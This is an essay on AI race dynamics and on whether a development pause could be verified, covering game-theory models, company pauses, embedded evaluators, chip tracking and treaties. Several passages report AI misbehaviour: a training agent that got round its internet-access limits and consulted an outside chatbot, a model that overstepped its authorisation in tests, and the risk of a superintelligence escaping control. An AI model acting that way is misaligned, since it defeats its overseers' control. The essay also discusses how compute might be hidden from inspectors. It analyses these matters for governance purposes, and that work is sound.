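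The point about weak teams has some experimental support. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that falling behind in a game led players to make unsafe choices. Two players who always chose the safe option could expect 59 points each, against 68 for two who always chose the unsafe one and had no disaster. Always choosing the unsafe option therefore left both players worse off on average only if the risk of disaster was above about 13 per cent. A game played for points is weak evidence about how a company would behave, but it suggests that losing companies are among those to worry about.

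### The "suicide region"

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches a much bleaker conclusion, that a warning shot alone will not slow the race and may speed it up. In Tan's model, two players decide when to deploy an AGI. Deployment costs *I*. The AGI is safe with probability *π*, and the player that deploys it then gains its value, *V*. In the simplest version the other player gets nothing. If the AGI isn't safe, both suffer a loss of *D*. The expected values are:

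- for the player that deploys first: *πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I*
- for the other: −(1 − *π*)*D*

The catastrophe term appears in both lines, so it cancels out when a player compares going first with going second. Going first is better whenever *V* is greater than *I*/*π*, however large *D* is. But deploying has a positive expected value only if *V* is greater than (*I* + (1 − *π*)*D*)/*π*. Tan calls the range between these two levels the suicide region, in which players rush to deploy something they expect to leave them worse off.

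For example, if *I* is 10, *π* is 50 per cent and *D* is 100, the suicide region runs from a value of 20 to 120. At a value of 60, the first player expects to lose 30 and the second to lose 50. Both would prefer that nobody deployed, but each would rather go first than second. Suppose an incident then convinces them that a catastrophe would be twice as bad. The lower limit stays at 20 and the upper one rises to 220, so the warning only widens the range of values at which they deploy even though both would prefer that nobody did.

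Fear of a catastrophe can also make rivals hurry. If each player thinks its own AGI has a 50 per cent chance of being safe and its rival's only 40 per cent, each believes it can cut the risk of catastrophe by 10 percentage points by winning. That reduction is worth 10 when *D*, the harm from a catastrophe, is 100, and 20 when *D* is 200, so the more a player fears a catastrophe, the more it wants to win. Tan calls this the "saviour premium" and attributes such thinking to the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. Amodei denies that Anthropic's strategy is to hurry to build a safe system before a rival builds an unsafe one. But he also writes that authoritarian states must not be allowed to build AI first, which is similar reasoning applied to countries.

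Tan's conclusion depends on the assumption that a player cannot reduce the risk by waiting. Safety improves with time in the model, but if one player holds back, the other deploys at once with the same chance of disaster. In the two-developer example, by contrast, caution cut the risk from 60 to 50 per cent against a fast rival and from 50 to 5 per cent against a careful one.

That difference determines whether the severity of a catastrophe affects the developer's choice. Suppose the developers in the higher-risk example value a catastrophe at −*K* instead of 0. Against a fast rival, racing is worth 24 − 0.6*K* and caution is worth 14 − 0.5*K*, so caution is better once *K* is above 100, even though the rival is racing. If the risk were 60 per cent whatever the developer did, both values would include −0.6*K* and the catastrophe term would cancel out, as it does in Tan's model.

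The assumption probably suits a company far behind the leaders, because the leaders would go ahead without that company and the danger would be much the same. It suits a leading company less well, since that company's speed affects how fast the others feel they must go. Tan also allows that a warning shot could work if it led governments to change what players stand to gain or lose. One such change would be to share the prize. In the numerical example, the loser would have to receive about 45 per cent of it before the two players waited as long as is best for them jointly. Sharing works in the original prisoner's dilemma too. If a company's own win were worth 70 to it and its rival's win 50, caution would be the better choice whatever the rival did, though only slightly better if the rival were fast.

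The other way is to make reckless developers pay. Nobody could collect damages after an extinction, so Tan suggests that developers put down a deposit beforehand and lose it if they deploy an AGI without an independent safety certificate. To remove the problem completely, the deposit would have to be twice the cost of the catastrophe to each player. Tan admits that no company or country could afford that, but thinks a smaller deposit would still help.

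### When rivals can answer each other

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, study two firms that can change speed at any time and can see what the other has done. Safety research advances at a steady rate, which is slower than a firm's top speed. A disaster, which would end both firms' profits for good, is possible only while the more advanced firm is ahead of what safety research can handle. They find three ranges of risk:

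- If the risk is low, both firms race.
- If it is moderate, racing and pacing are both stable, as in a stag hunt.
- If it is high, pacing is stable and all-out racing is not.

In this model, more danger leads to more restraint, the opposite of Tan's result, because the leading firm sets the level of risk for both firms and can make everyone safer by slowing down. When the risk is high enough, the leader gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does.

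In the middle range, the leader's choice depends on what it expects the rival to do after catching up. In one example, a leader that slows down against a rival determined to race ends up with 1.5 per cent less than if it had raced from the start. That figure depends on the numbers used in the example, but it shows that slowing down alone need not be ruinous. A leader that has already gone far beyond what is safe prefers to keep racing, because it would have to wait too long for safety research to catch up.

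Fudenberg and Koh also find that secrecy makes pacing harder, because a firm that can hide a new AI model for months can build a large lead before its rival responds. Armstrong and colleagues found that secrecy makes the race safer. The results differ because the teams in Armstrong's analysis choose their level of safety once and cannot react to one another. AI companies can react, so Fudenberg and Koh's newer result is probably the better guide.

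Unlike real companies, both firms in this model know exactly where danger begins. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) cites experiments on climate cooperation in which players had to contribute enough money to prevent a disaster. When they were unsure how much was enough, cooperation collapsed, even among players who wanted it to succeed. An incident may therefore do more good by showing where the danger starts than by showing how bad it could be.

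### A pledge to pause, withdrawn

The clearest case of a company behaving as the prisoner's dilemma predicts came in February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under its rewritten safety policy, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. The newsletter Transformer covered the change in *The end of voluntary pauses*.

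In the first example, a developer that keeps an unconditional promise to be careful gets 19.6, while its fast rival gets 64.4. Anthropic's new position is closer to that of the leader in Fudenberg and Koh's model, which can wait while others catch up. But a company that rarely leads by more than a few months may seldom think its lead is large enough to wait. Mengesha notes that Anthropic's rules also let it lower its safeguards if another developer passes a capability threshold without similar ones, and calls this a relaxation of its commitments.

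Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, gave a respectable defence of changing such policies. He argued that companies should publish rough safety commitments early and revise them often, as they do with software, because a fully researched version could take decades. He expected critics to complain about a lack of rigour, but thought it more useful to ask how often companies revised their policies and whether they settled the open questions. This is a good reason to change a test that turns out to measure the wrong thing, but a weaker reason to withdraw a promise to stop. In a stag hunt, such a promise is useful because rivals can rely on it, which they can't do if the company treats it as a draft.

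In June Anthropic offered to slow down if its rivals did the same. Tech Trenches called this "a pledge that never has to be kept", arguing that one rival will always refuse. That is a fair prediction if the race is a prisoner's dilemma, where each developer does better by racing whatever the others do. If the race is a stag hunt, where each developer does best by being careful as long as the others are too, a sensible developer should make this kind of offer, though somebody still has to get everyone to accept it together.

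### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI held back its work several times in 2026. On 7 August, Reuters reported, the company said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached its "critical" level of capability, and paused internal work on the model that did not meet stricter controls. On 18 August it said it had stopped some training of its latest models for two weeks after the attack on Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, it also delayed its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) until 28 August. OpenAI began to release Astra six days after that run started.

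A longer interruption followed after an agent in a training run got round limits on its internet access on 20 September and consulted an outside chatbot. The Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI stopped that run and said it would pause all other tool-based training, testing and use of its most capable models. The Associated Press added that training would resume only when the company was confident in its new safeguards. On 28 September Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release publicly in October. In internal tests the model had not reliably stayed within what it was authorised to do.

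In a simple prisoner's dilemma, a company wouldn't make any of these pauses alone. But in that game both developers share the harm, and most of these pauses dealt with harm that would fall first on OpenAI. If its agents break into another company, OpenAI faces the lawsuits and investigations. A model that ignores its instructions is also a poor product. The pauses are good evidence that a company will stop to fix its own failures, even in the middle of a race. They are much weaker evidence that it would accept falling behind because of a danger its rivals were creating too.

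Meta's conduct fits the same explanation. In September Mark Zuckerberg said that Meta had delayed one of its Muse models over safety and security concerns. In the same remarks, as ETV Bharat reported them, he implied that the industry did not need to slow down.

### Anthropic's six weeks

Anthropic's delay is a better test because no accident prompted it. The company put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Lotz reports that the company wanted the time mainly to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment, and that Amodei said the delay was not a response to a security incident or a credible fear of one. If the company isn't satisfied in January, it will wait longer.

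The delay puts Anthropic at a disadvantage. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that Anthropic moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work, mainly from the teams that train and run its models. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is nearly half of a three-month lead. If the length of the tasks that models can complete doubles every four months, a rival that keeps going can increase that length by about 27 per cent in six weeks.

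But the pause delays Anthropic less than a complete six-week halt would. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), Amodei acknowledges that smaller research projects have continued, which will make up for part of the delay. Anthropic also benefits, since the weights it is protecting are its most valuable secret. UA.News reports that Anthropic has also dealt with more than 18,000 weaknesses in its own systems. A company with no interest in anyone else's safety might have done some of this work anyway.

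Anthropic may have lost more in an earlier case. Tech Trenches reports that Amodei wrote in October that the company had held back Mythos from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". But holding back a release doesn't necessarily slow research, because a company can keep using an unreleased model itself. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a long gap between building a model and releasing it makes rivals harder to reassure.

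### What rivals did meanwhile

Google kept releasing models, including four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker. Google says the last of these ranks first on an index of coding agents. Anthropic's customers saw no slowdown either. The company released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, ten days after Amodei's first essay on pacing, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, according to Tech Trenches.

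These releases don't show that Google took advantage of Anthropic's delay. Google must have started training the models well before, and the public didn't hear of the delay until late October. A better test would be whether Google and OpenAI start their next large training runs earlier or later because Anthropic waited, but outsiders can't see those dates.

Amodei expects good examples to spread through hiring. When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks the recruit to tell the companies they turned down. After a few have done so, he says, those companies "become much more interested" in the practice. If he is right, caution helps a company recruit, which gives each company a reason to be careful even without an agreement or law. Mowshowitz likes the idea but warns that applicants who want to fit in at Anthropic may name the practice they think it wants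 to hear about, which would give other companies a false impression of what matters to recruits.

The idea is more convincing for practices that require little sacrifice. OpenAI quickly matched Anthropic's promise to admit outside evaluators, but a six-week delay is harder to match because a company would have to give up time.

### What the share price can tell us

Tech Trenches reports that Anthropic's shares rose by about 7 per cent on the morning of 30 November, after investors heard about the delay. If they had thought it would badly damage the company, the shares should have fallen. The rise looks like evidence that a company can slow down without being punished, but there are three problems with that interpretation.

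Investors already knew about the delay. Tech Trenches found it in Anthropic's 26 October prospectus, where the company wrote that it had recently put off pretraining a new model for "more than a month" to protect its weights. Anthropic listed this among the risks to investors and warned that safety measures could slow it relative to its competitors. By 30 November the share price should already have reflected most of the cost.

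The timing also distorted demand for Anthropic's shares, because MSCI, which compiles stock market indexes, was due to add the company to its global indexes at the close of trading that day. Funds that copy those indexes had to buy the shares regardless of what Amodei had written.

The essay also contained good news for shareholders. Amodei wrote that Anthropic was replacing other companies' software with its own, and that Claude had made this faster. Mynavi News reports that shares in Salesforce, Adobe and Workday fell during the day as that passage attracted attention. Investors may have been buying Anthropic because its product seemed able to replace theirs. The rise shows that the announcement caused no panic, but it doesn't show what a longer delay would cost.

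### A pause that nobody else can see

Tech Trenches mainly objects that nobody outside Anthropic can confirm that it paused. Outsiders never saw the original date in November and won't see the day training begins. Anthropic also decides when its security is good enough to continue. The blog's writer does believe the company postponed something, because a false statement in a prospectus could get it into legal trouble. But the prospectus is evidence only of a delay of more than a month, not of how well the company used the time.

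Anthropic's 14-day wait is even harder to check, because the company itself decides which projects are exempt as safety research. The line is often unclear, since a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it more useful. An outside evaluator could judge such cases, as Amodei suggests, but Tech Trenches notes that his essay doesn't say anyone will check the 14 days or publish a record of which projects used the model. Amodei himself writes that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution".

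If Anthropic slows down, the extra weeks may make its next model safer, whether or not anyone else knows about them. But a rival that can't tell whether Anthropic has slowed down has no more reason to be careful than if Anthropic had kept going, even if Anthropic is entirely honest.

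## Whether an agreement could be checked and enforced

A developer willing to slow down if its rivals do needs a way to know that they have. A rival that wanted to cheat could try to hide a large training run, several small ones, research into better methods, a stolen model, or research that AI does inside the company. Inspectors would have a good chance of finding a very large training run, but almost no chance of finding a new idea.

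Governments may need to control more than training, because limits on training come too late if a dangerous model already exists. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) also considers limits on inference (running a finished model) and post-training (adapting one).

### Large training runs

The statistician William Fithian estimates in an interview with Nautilus that OpenAI probably needed more than 100,000 chips and four to six months to train GPT-6 Astra. He says the Texas site is larger than Central Park. If each chip draws about 1.5 kilowatts, including cooling, 100,000 chips need 150 megawatts, enough for a small city. Satellites can photograph a site that large, and its electricity supplier knows about it.

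A data centre used to train AI is easy to find, but it is much harder to learn what its chips are doing. It looks much like a data centre that serves customers, and no treaty gives foreign inspectors the right to go in and check.

One proposal for limiting hidden computing is to meter the power supply. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) examined this using measurements on Nvidia A100 chips, assuming a tamper-proof meter and an operator who was trying to cheat. Power readings alone limited hidden computing only weakly, because the energy a calculation uses depends partly on choices the operator makes, so one reading can fit very different amounts of work. The limit became much tighter if inspectors could also rerun the declared work and restrict how the operator ran the chips. Counters inside the chips could supply more detail, but the operator controls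 the chips, and the tamper-resistant versions inspectors would need do not exist yet.

Inspectors could instead try to confirm that a data centre only runs models and never trains them. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training* describes three ways to make this check convincing, any of which would be enough: account for more than 95 per cent of the computation, wipe the chips' memory every few minutes so that training cannot build up, or recompute the outputs closely enough that almost no hidden information could leave. According to the paper, no known prototype met the standard.

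Counting chips is easier at the factory. *Measured from the feed* (2026) cites an estimate that the four largest designers of AI chips used about 90 per cent of the world's advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory in 2025, but only 12 per cent of its advanced logic production. An inspector at a packaging plant would therefore see mostly AI chips, while an inspector at a logic factory would have to separate AI chips from those made for phones and other products.

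Chips are hard to track once they are sold. *5G CATS* (2026) points out that American export controls govern sales and don't confirm where the chips end up. On 1 October 2026 American authorities arrested the owner of a California server business. The indictment alleges that more than $300 million worth of servers went to China through Malaysia and Singapore on false paperwork. Nvidia chips worth an estimated $1 billion reportedly reached restricted destinations in three months of 2025. At $30,000 each, that would be about 33,000 chips, a third of the number behind GPT-6 Astra, though mostly of older types. In the cases that reached court, investigators reconstructed the route from shipping and payment records months or years later.

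Chips that reported their location would shorten that delay. Nvidia has built technology for this, according to a December 2025 Reuters report cited in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026), and *5G CATS* proposes authorising chips over mobile phone networks. Location checks could expose smuggling, but they would not detect a declared data centre that broke the rules without moving its chips.

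### Small and scattered runs

A cluster of 1,000 chips needs about 1.5 megawatts, no more than a large hospital. A cheat could also divide a training run among several sites, though this would slow the run because the sites have to keep exchanging results. Governments have no system for finding runs of this size. They could register every advanced chip and require cloud companies to report large customers, but each time the size of run that matters falls, they would have many more places to watch.

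*Is a pause enforceable*, which announces a paper called *How to Catch a GPU*, suggests that every pause policy may have a breakdown point, a size below which training runs are too small to police. It is therefore more useful to ask how quickly dangerous runs will shrink towards that size than whether a pause is enforceable at all.

### Why a fixed cap weakens

Suppose a treaty bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, as MIRI's draft would, and training methods become three times as efficient every year. After five years, a run at the limit could produce a model that would take 3⁵, or 243, times as much compute with today's methods. That is 2.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about 80 times what DeepSeek-V3 took. If methods became six times as efficient every year, the factor would be 6⁵, or 7,776.

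The table uses the same arithmetic to show how a large run becomes a small one. It starts from 100,000 chips, roughly Fithian's figure for GPT-6 Astra, and keeps the length of the run and the quality of the chips fixed.

| Efficiency gain per year | What the same cap buys after five years | Chips needed to repeat the run after five years | Time until 1,000 chips are enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No more than today | 100,000 | Never |
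| 1.2 times | 2.5 times as much | 40,000 | 25 years |
| 1.5 times | 7.6 times as much | 13,000 | 11 years |
| 3 times | 243 times as much | 410 | 4.2 years |
| 6 times | 7,776 times as much | 13 | 2.6 years |

Nobody knows whether a threefold yearly gain could continue for five years, and some improvements work only in very large runs. But the table shows why MIRI wants to halt research as well as large training runs. Even an imperfect research halt would help a great deal. If it cut the yearly gain from 3 times to 1.2 times, inspectors would have 25 years instead of four before they had to look for clusters of 1,000 chips.

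A treaty could lower its cap every year instead. To cancel out five years of threefold yearly gains, the cap would have to fall to about 4 × 10²¹ FLOP, and inspectors would then have to find runs 243 times smaller than at the start. A cap on compute also slows research somewhat, since researchers need chips to test their ideas. Automated research would speed progress up and could move the world from the threefold row of the table to the sixfold one.

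### Research into better methods

No instrument can detect a new training method, because a researcher can work one out on paper, test it on a few chips and carry it to another country in her head. MIRI's treaty would have officials question researchers, and whistleblowers might report forbidden work. Beyond that, governments would have to rely on ordinary spying.

Outsiders can detect secret research by noticing what scientists have stopped doing. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American physicists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and wrote to Stalin that they must be working on a bomb. If a country's best AI researchers stopped publishing and stopped changing jobs, rivals might suspect a secret project. But these changes would be harder to notice in AI, because leading companies already keep much of their work secret, and a project that used AI for most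 of its research would need fewer people.

### Stolen models

A country could respect every limit on training and still steal a model trained elsewhere. *We need a hardware moratorium now* cites a RAND finding that no leading developer comes close to the security needed to keep out the most capable states, and adds that nobody can recall leaked weights. Better security is the only protection in use, and a skilled thief may leave no sign of the theft.

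Someone who steals a model's weights still needs chips to run it. In *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, Toby Ord of the University of Oxford examines what happens as developers get more of a model's ability from the compute they spend running it. He concludes that securing the weights becomes somewhat less important if developers spend that compute mainly on serving users. A small group with stolen weights and a few hundred chips would then get much less out of the model than its owner does. A government with its own data centres would be much less limited.

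### Research by AI inside a company

A company that uses its models to develop their successors runs them on the same chips that serve its customers, and the two uses look alike from outside. Freedom Bunker quotes Google's Logan Kilpatrick as saying in September that the company was "seeing all these early signs of recursive self-improvement", a claim that nobody outside Google could have checked from satellite photographs or electricity bills.

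Limits based on capability are no easier to check. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) write in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* that developers' published thresholds differ a good deal, and that outsiders have no reliable way to confirm that a model has crossed one. Enforcing either kind of limit requires someone independent inside the company.

### Evaluators inside the companies

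American bank regulators keep examiners inside the largest banks year-round. The examiners read internal reports, question staff and look for risks that the bank has missed or played down. Their findings mostly stay confidential, but their agencies can order the bank to change. Amodei cited this precedent when he proposed embedded evaluators, which he called the key step for making promises about pacing verifiable.

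Anthropic let in the first full team of outside evaluators, from METR, on 15 October. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR employees received company hardware, office space and tools much like those of Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic cannot veto what they publish. It can remove material in a few categories, such as customer data and some details of model architecture, but METR may tell the public whether it thinks each removal was justified. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) describes this as the top level of a system in which evaluators at the lowest level need Anthropic's permission to publish.

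OpenAI has moved more cautiously. METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to OpenAI for a trial in the summer. They found flaws in its monitoring system, and OpenAI says it has fixed them, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations. One of them, Apollo Research, will study whether models could secretly work against their developers. METR will concentrate on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

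| | Summer trial at OpenAI | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team | Two people | Six people | Six people |
| Period | 21 July to 11 August | From October | Four months |
| Access | Code, documents and some technical staff | Close to that of Anthropic's own risk team | Selected models, data and approved staff |
| Publication | A broad summary | Its own assessments, without prior approval | Two reports |
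| Removals by the company | Evaluators could not disclose them independently | Evaluators may say whether they were justified | Evaluators may explain how they affect the conclusions |

Altman had promised "employee-like access" in September. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, says that only two of the four organisations seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal chat. OpenAI replies that such work has no standards yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Mowshowitz explains in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Apollo can publish what an evaluator learns in conversation with an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. OpenAI can refuse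 to confirm it, but Apollo may then disclose the refusal. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that the company has the final say on much of what outsiders may investigate.

Companies have reason to be cautious about outside evaluators, who could carry secrets from one developer to the next. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality, the strictest of which keeps information from most of METR's own staff. Bank examiners pose the same risk, and they face legal penalties if they leak.

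Unlike a bank, which cannot turn its examiners away, the AI companies chose their evaluators and agreed the terms with them. The number of evaluators also matters. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," says Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. Even a large team can miss a great deal. In 2012 JPMorgan Chase lost about $6 billion on trades made in London while roughly 100 examiners worked inside the bank, none of them in the office responsible.

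According to reports so far, the evaluators assess the safety of models and safeguards, and nobody has asked them to certify how fast a company is developing AI. To do that, they would need the company's records of who used which chips and for what. The Chinese government would also have little reason to believe an American nonprofit about an American company, so an agreement between the US and China would need inspectors both governments trusted.

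### The "hardwired" pause

In early October 2026 more than two dozen researchers from American, British and Canadian institutions proposed enforcing a pause through the chips themselves. Fithian and the philosopher Wesley Holliday, both of the University of California, Berkeley, are among them. Their plan assumes that the United States and China both want to pause but don't trust each other. It would work roughly as follows:

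1. Manufacturers stop making chips that can train frontier models.
2. They make inference-only chips instead, which run existing models efficiently but are of no practical use for training new ones. The chips could be designed to accept only approved models.
3. Governments register the training chips already sold and check that nobody trains frontier models on them.
4. As the new chips become plentiful, governments phase the old ones out.
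5. The pause lasts about ten years.

People could go on using AI, and the economy would keep most of its benefits. In the Mint article *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, three of the researchers add that scientists could still use training chips for declared work in internationally governed "preserves".

People who think an agreement could be checked and enforced point to how few companies can make advanced chips. Only ASML, in the Netherlands, sells the most advanced machines for printing circuits. Shipping one machine takes 20 trucks and three cargo planes. ASML gets its mirrors from one German company, Zeiss. Fithian thinks that a few governments could control the supply of new chips, and that neither superpower could secretly build its own supply chain.

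Companies have already built inference-only chips. *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (2026) recounts that Google designed its first AI chip, announced in 2016, for running models and built a different one for training. A company called Taalas makes a chip with one model's weights built in, and *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) credits it with ten times the performance of an ordinary AI chip. Chips like Taalas's sell poorly now because models go out of date quickly, but a pause would remove that drawback. However, Google was only trying to make its chip efficient, and nobody has shown that an inference-only chip would stop a determined owner with a government's resources from training on it.

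The most immediate difficulty is the chips already sold. Fithian expects to find the vast majority of them because they are expensive and businesses record them to save tax. That is probably true of honest owners, but buyers of smuggled chips have no such reason to keep good records, and the authors accept that a pause might fail without a thorough census. Until the old chips were gone, governments would also depend on checks that nobody has yet made reliable. Fithian concedes that the tools need more time but thinks early versions would be good enough, since a cheater would have to hide hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years to get well ahead of today's frontier.

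He is right about today's training methods. But if training efficiency tripled every year for ten years, training GPT-6 Astra would take two chips instead of 100,000. If it grew 1.5 times a year, training would take about 1,700. The paper acknowledges that better algorithms would make cheating easier to hide, and says the length of the pause depends on how fast they improve. A ten-year pause would probably need limits on research too, which the chips can't enforce. Inference-only chips could even speed up that research by running the AI models that do it.

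Reinforcement learning may offer a way around chips designed only for inference. Much of its computing goes into letting a model attempt tasks, which is inference. A cheater could run the attempts on inference-only chips and use a smaller number of hidden training chips to update the model. Chips with fixed weights would prevent this because they could not run the updated model. Chips that accept any approved model would prevent it only as long as nobody broke the lock that keeps out unapproved ones.

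A pause on new models would also protect the companies that own the approved ones, even though their race had made the pause necessary. The authors warn that these companies could become "privileged monopolists" unless regulators stopped them from exploiting their position.

### The comparison with nuclear inspection

The International Atomic Energy Agency checks each country's declaration of its nuclear material. Its inspectors measure the material, seal containers, install cameras and take swabs that can reveal undeclared work. One of their goals is to detect the loss of 8 kilograms of plutonium, about enough for a bomb, within roughly a month. The system failed badly in Iraq, which ran a secret weapons programme alongside its inspected sites until 1991. The agency then gained wider powers to look beyond what countries declare.

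Chips, like nuclear material, are scarce and hard to make, but they leave no radioactive trace and have many harmless uses. Anthropic wrote in June that "training runs are far easier to conceal than missile silos" (quoted in *Anthropic calls for AI pause button to let humans take stock*, Los Angeles Times, 2026). A dangerous model may also need far fewer chips in ten years than it does now, whereas a bomb will still need about as much plutonium.

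Nuclear negotiators use the term "breakout time" for how long a country would need to make enough material for a bomb if it abandoned its promises. The 2015 agreement with Iran aimed to keep it at a year or more. *AI breakout time* applies the idea to a pause in AI development. It argues that the higher governments set the limit on capability, the less time anyone who cheats would need to reach dangerous capabilities, because more capable models speed up research. This is a reason to pause early rather than wait for more informative models.

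*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) calculates how breakout time might change during a pause between the United States and China. In the main example, one country starts six months behind and would need 12 months to catch up if it cheated. After two years, the lagging country would need only 5.7 months, because both countries keep installing chips during the pause. As the time to respond shrinks, each side must spend more on monitoring, and after 18.9 months the monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth to them. Halving the cost of monitoring would extend the agreement to 31.8 months, and doubling it would rule the agreement out from the start.

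These dates come from an invented scenario, not a forecast. But the mechanism is plausible, and it is a reason to control chip production as well as training. If nobody could make more training chips, the compute available for a secret run would stop growing, and the time to respond would shrink much more slowly.

Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI* doubts that a treaty would work. It notes that four more countries have acquired nuclear weapons since the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and it credits American military protection more than the treaty for keeping others from doing so. Three of the four never joined the treaty, and North Korea left before its first test. Four is also far fewer than many officials feared in the 1960s. That counts as a success for a treaty meant to limit the number of nuclear powers, but if a single superintelligence could escape control, one violator would be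 enough to make an AI treaty fail.

### Antitrust law

In the United States, antitrust law is an obstacle even to a domestic slowdown agreed between companies, which would not need a treaty. The Sherman Act forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and a promise among OpenAI, Google and Anthropic to delay better products could look like a cartel. Executives can go to prison for the worst offences, and injured customers can sue for three times their losses.

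Good intentions are not a reliable defence under antitrust law. In 1978 a society of engineers defended its ban on price competition among members by arguing to the US Supreme Court that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The court held that the law did not allow a defence based on the idea that competition itself was dangerous. AI companies that agreed to slow down for safety would be making a very similar argument. The government has also treated an agreement to go slowly as an offence in itself. In 1969 it sued the American car makers for conspiring to delay equipment that reduced pollution.

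The antitrust risk depends on how the developers coordinate. *Coordinated Pausing* describes four versions of a scheme in which AI developers pause after a failed test. If each developer pauses independently under public pressure, there may be no agreement to challenge. Developers that promise one another to pause run the greatest risk, and hiring a shared auditor to tell them all when to stop might not remove it. If the law requires every developer to pause, they are complying with the law.

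Short of requiring a pause, the government could protect an agreement between companies from antitrust suits. Congress could exempt it, or the Justice Department could say in advance that it does not intend to sue, though that would not stop private lawsuits. The Defense Production Act already gives companies a defence when they act under a government-approved voluntary agreement. Officials would need to supervise any such agreement, since the leading companies could use it to shut out newcomers.

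### Penalties and countries that stay out

A government can punish its own companies in familiar ways. *Statement* (Aguirre, 2026) calls for licences before development and before release, criminal liability for executives whose systems cause significant harm, and the exclusion of unsafe companies from a country's market. Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, wants every country to adopt these measures. Exclusion would let a large market such as the European Union put pressure on American developers without the US government's help, but it would have less effect on a model that its developer used only internally.

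Countries are harder to punish. The mildest penalty for cheating is that the other side starts racing again. Suppose undetected cheating would gain a country 100, while a country caught in time would gain nothing and lose 50 from the renewed race. Cheating is then a bad bet only if the chance of being caught is above two thirds. If the treaty's members also cut off the cheat's supply of chips and machine parts, and this raises its loss to 200, the chance only has to be above one third. Strong penalties can make up for imperfect inspection, but only if inspectors find the cheating in time. No later penalty would deter a country that expected a superintelligence to put it beyond punishment.

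Some countries will stay out of any agreement. Only 22 countries, led by Finland and Norway, adopted a declaration on 21 September that AI must remain under human control. Most countries outside an agreement could do little at first, because they lack the chips, and members could refuse to sell them more. The Montreal Protocol similarly banned trade in CFCs with countries that had not joined, which gave them a reason to join. Like a fixed cap, a ban on chip sales would become less effective as training needs fewer chips, because more of the countries outside could train AI with the chips they already have.

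China and the United States are different, since neither needs the other's permission. Fithian thinks the world could slow a determined superpower a lot, but that forcing one to pause would be much harder. The remaining option is the standoff Barnett and Scher describe, in which countries are deterred by the threat of sabotage. It would need no treaty, but countries would still have to verify what was happening in one another's projects, and a mistake could lead to an attack.

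### A year or several decades

Governments could enforce a slowdown of about a year with methods close to those they have now, because there are few frontier companies and a training run like GPT-6 Astra's would still need about 33,000 chips after a year of threefold efficiency gains. As a stopgap, the AI Futures Project suggests requiring companies to spend all their compute on serving customers. An American law could impose this without a treaty, and evaluators with access to the companies' computing records could check compliance. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* is also more hopeful about domestic rules than international ones.

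A pause of five or ten years needs China's agreement, a count of the world's training chips and cheaper monitoring than anyone has built. The Institute for Progress recommends that Washington use its talks with Beijing to start preparing these methods now. The AI Futures Project told Axios that its proposal, Plan A, would stretch development over "maybe a decade or so". That is several times as long as Gan's main example can support.

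Stopping for decades would require control of chip factories, limits on research, penalties that deter even powerful states, participation by almost every country, and American support through seven or eight presidential terms. If training efficiency improved by more than about 17 per cent a year, 1,000 hidden chips would be enough to repeat today's largest training runs within 30 years. MIRI cites a threefold improvement each year, which is a gain of 200 per cent.
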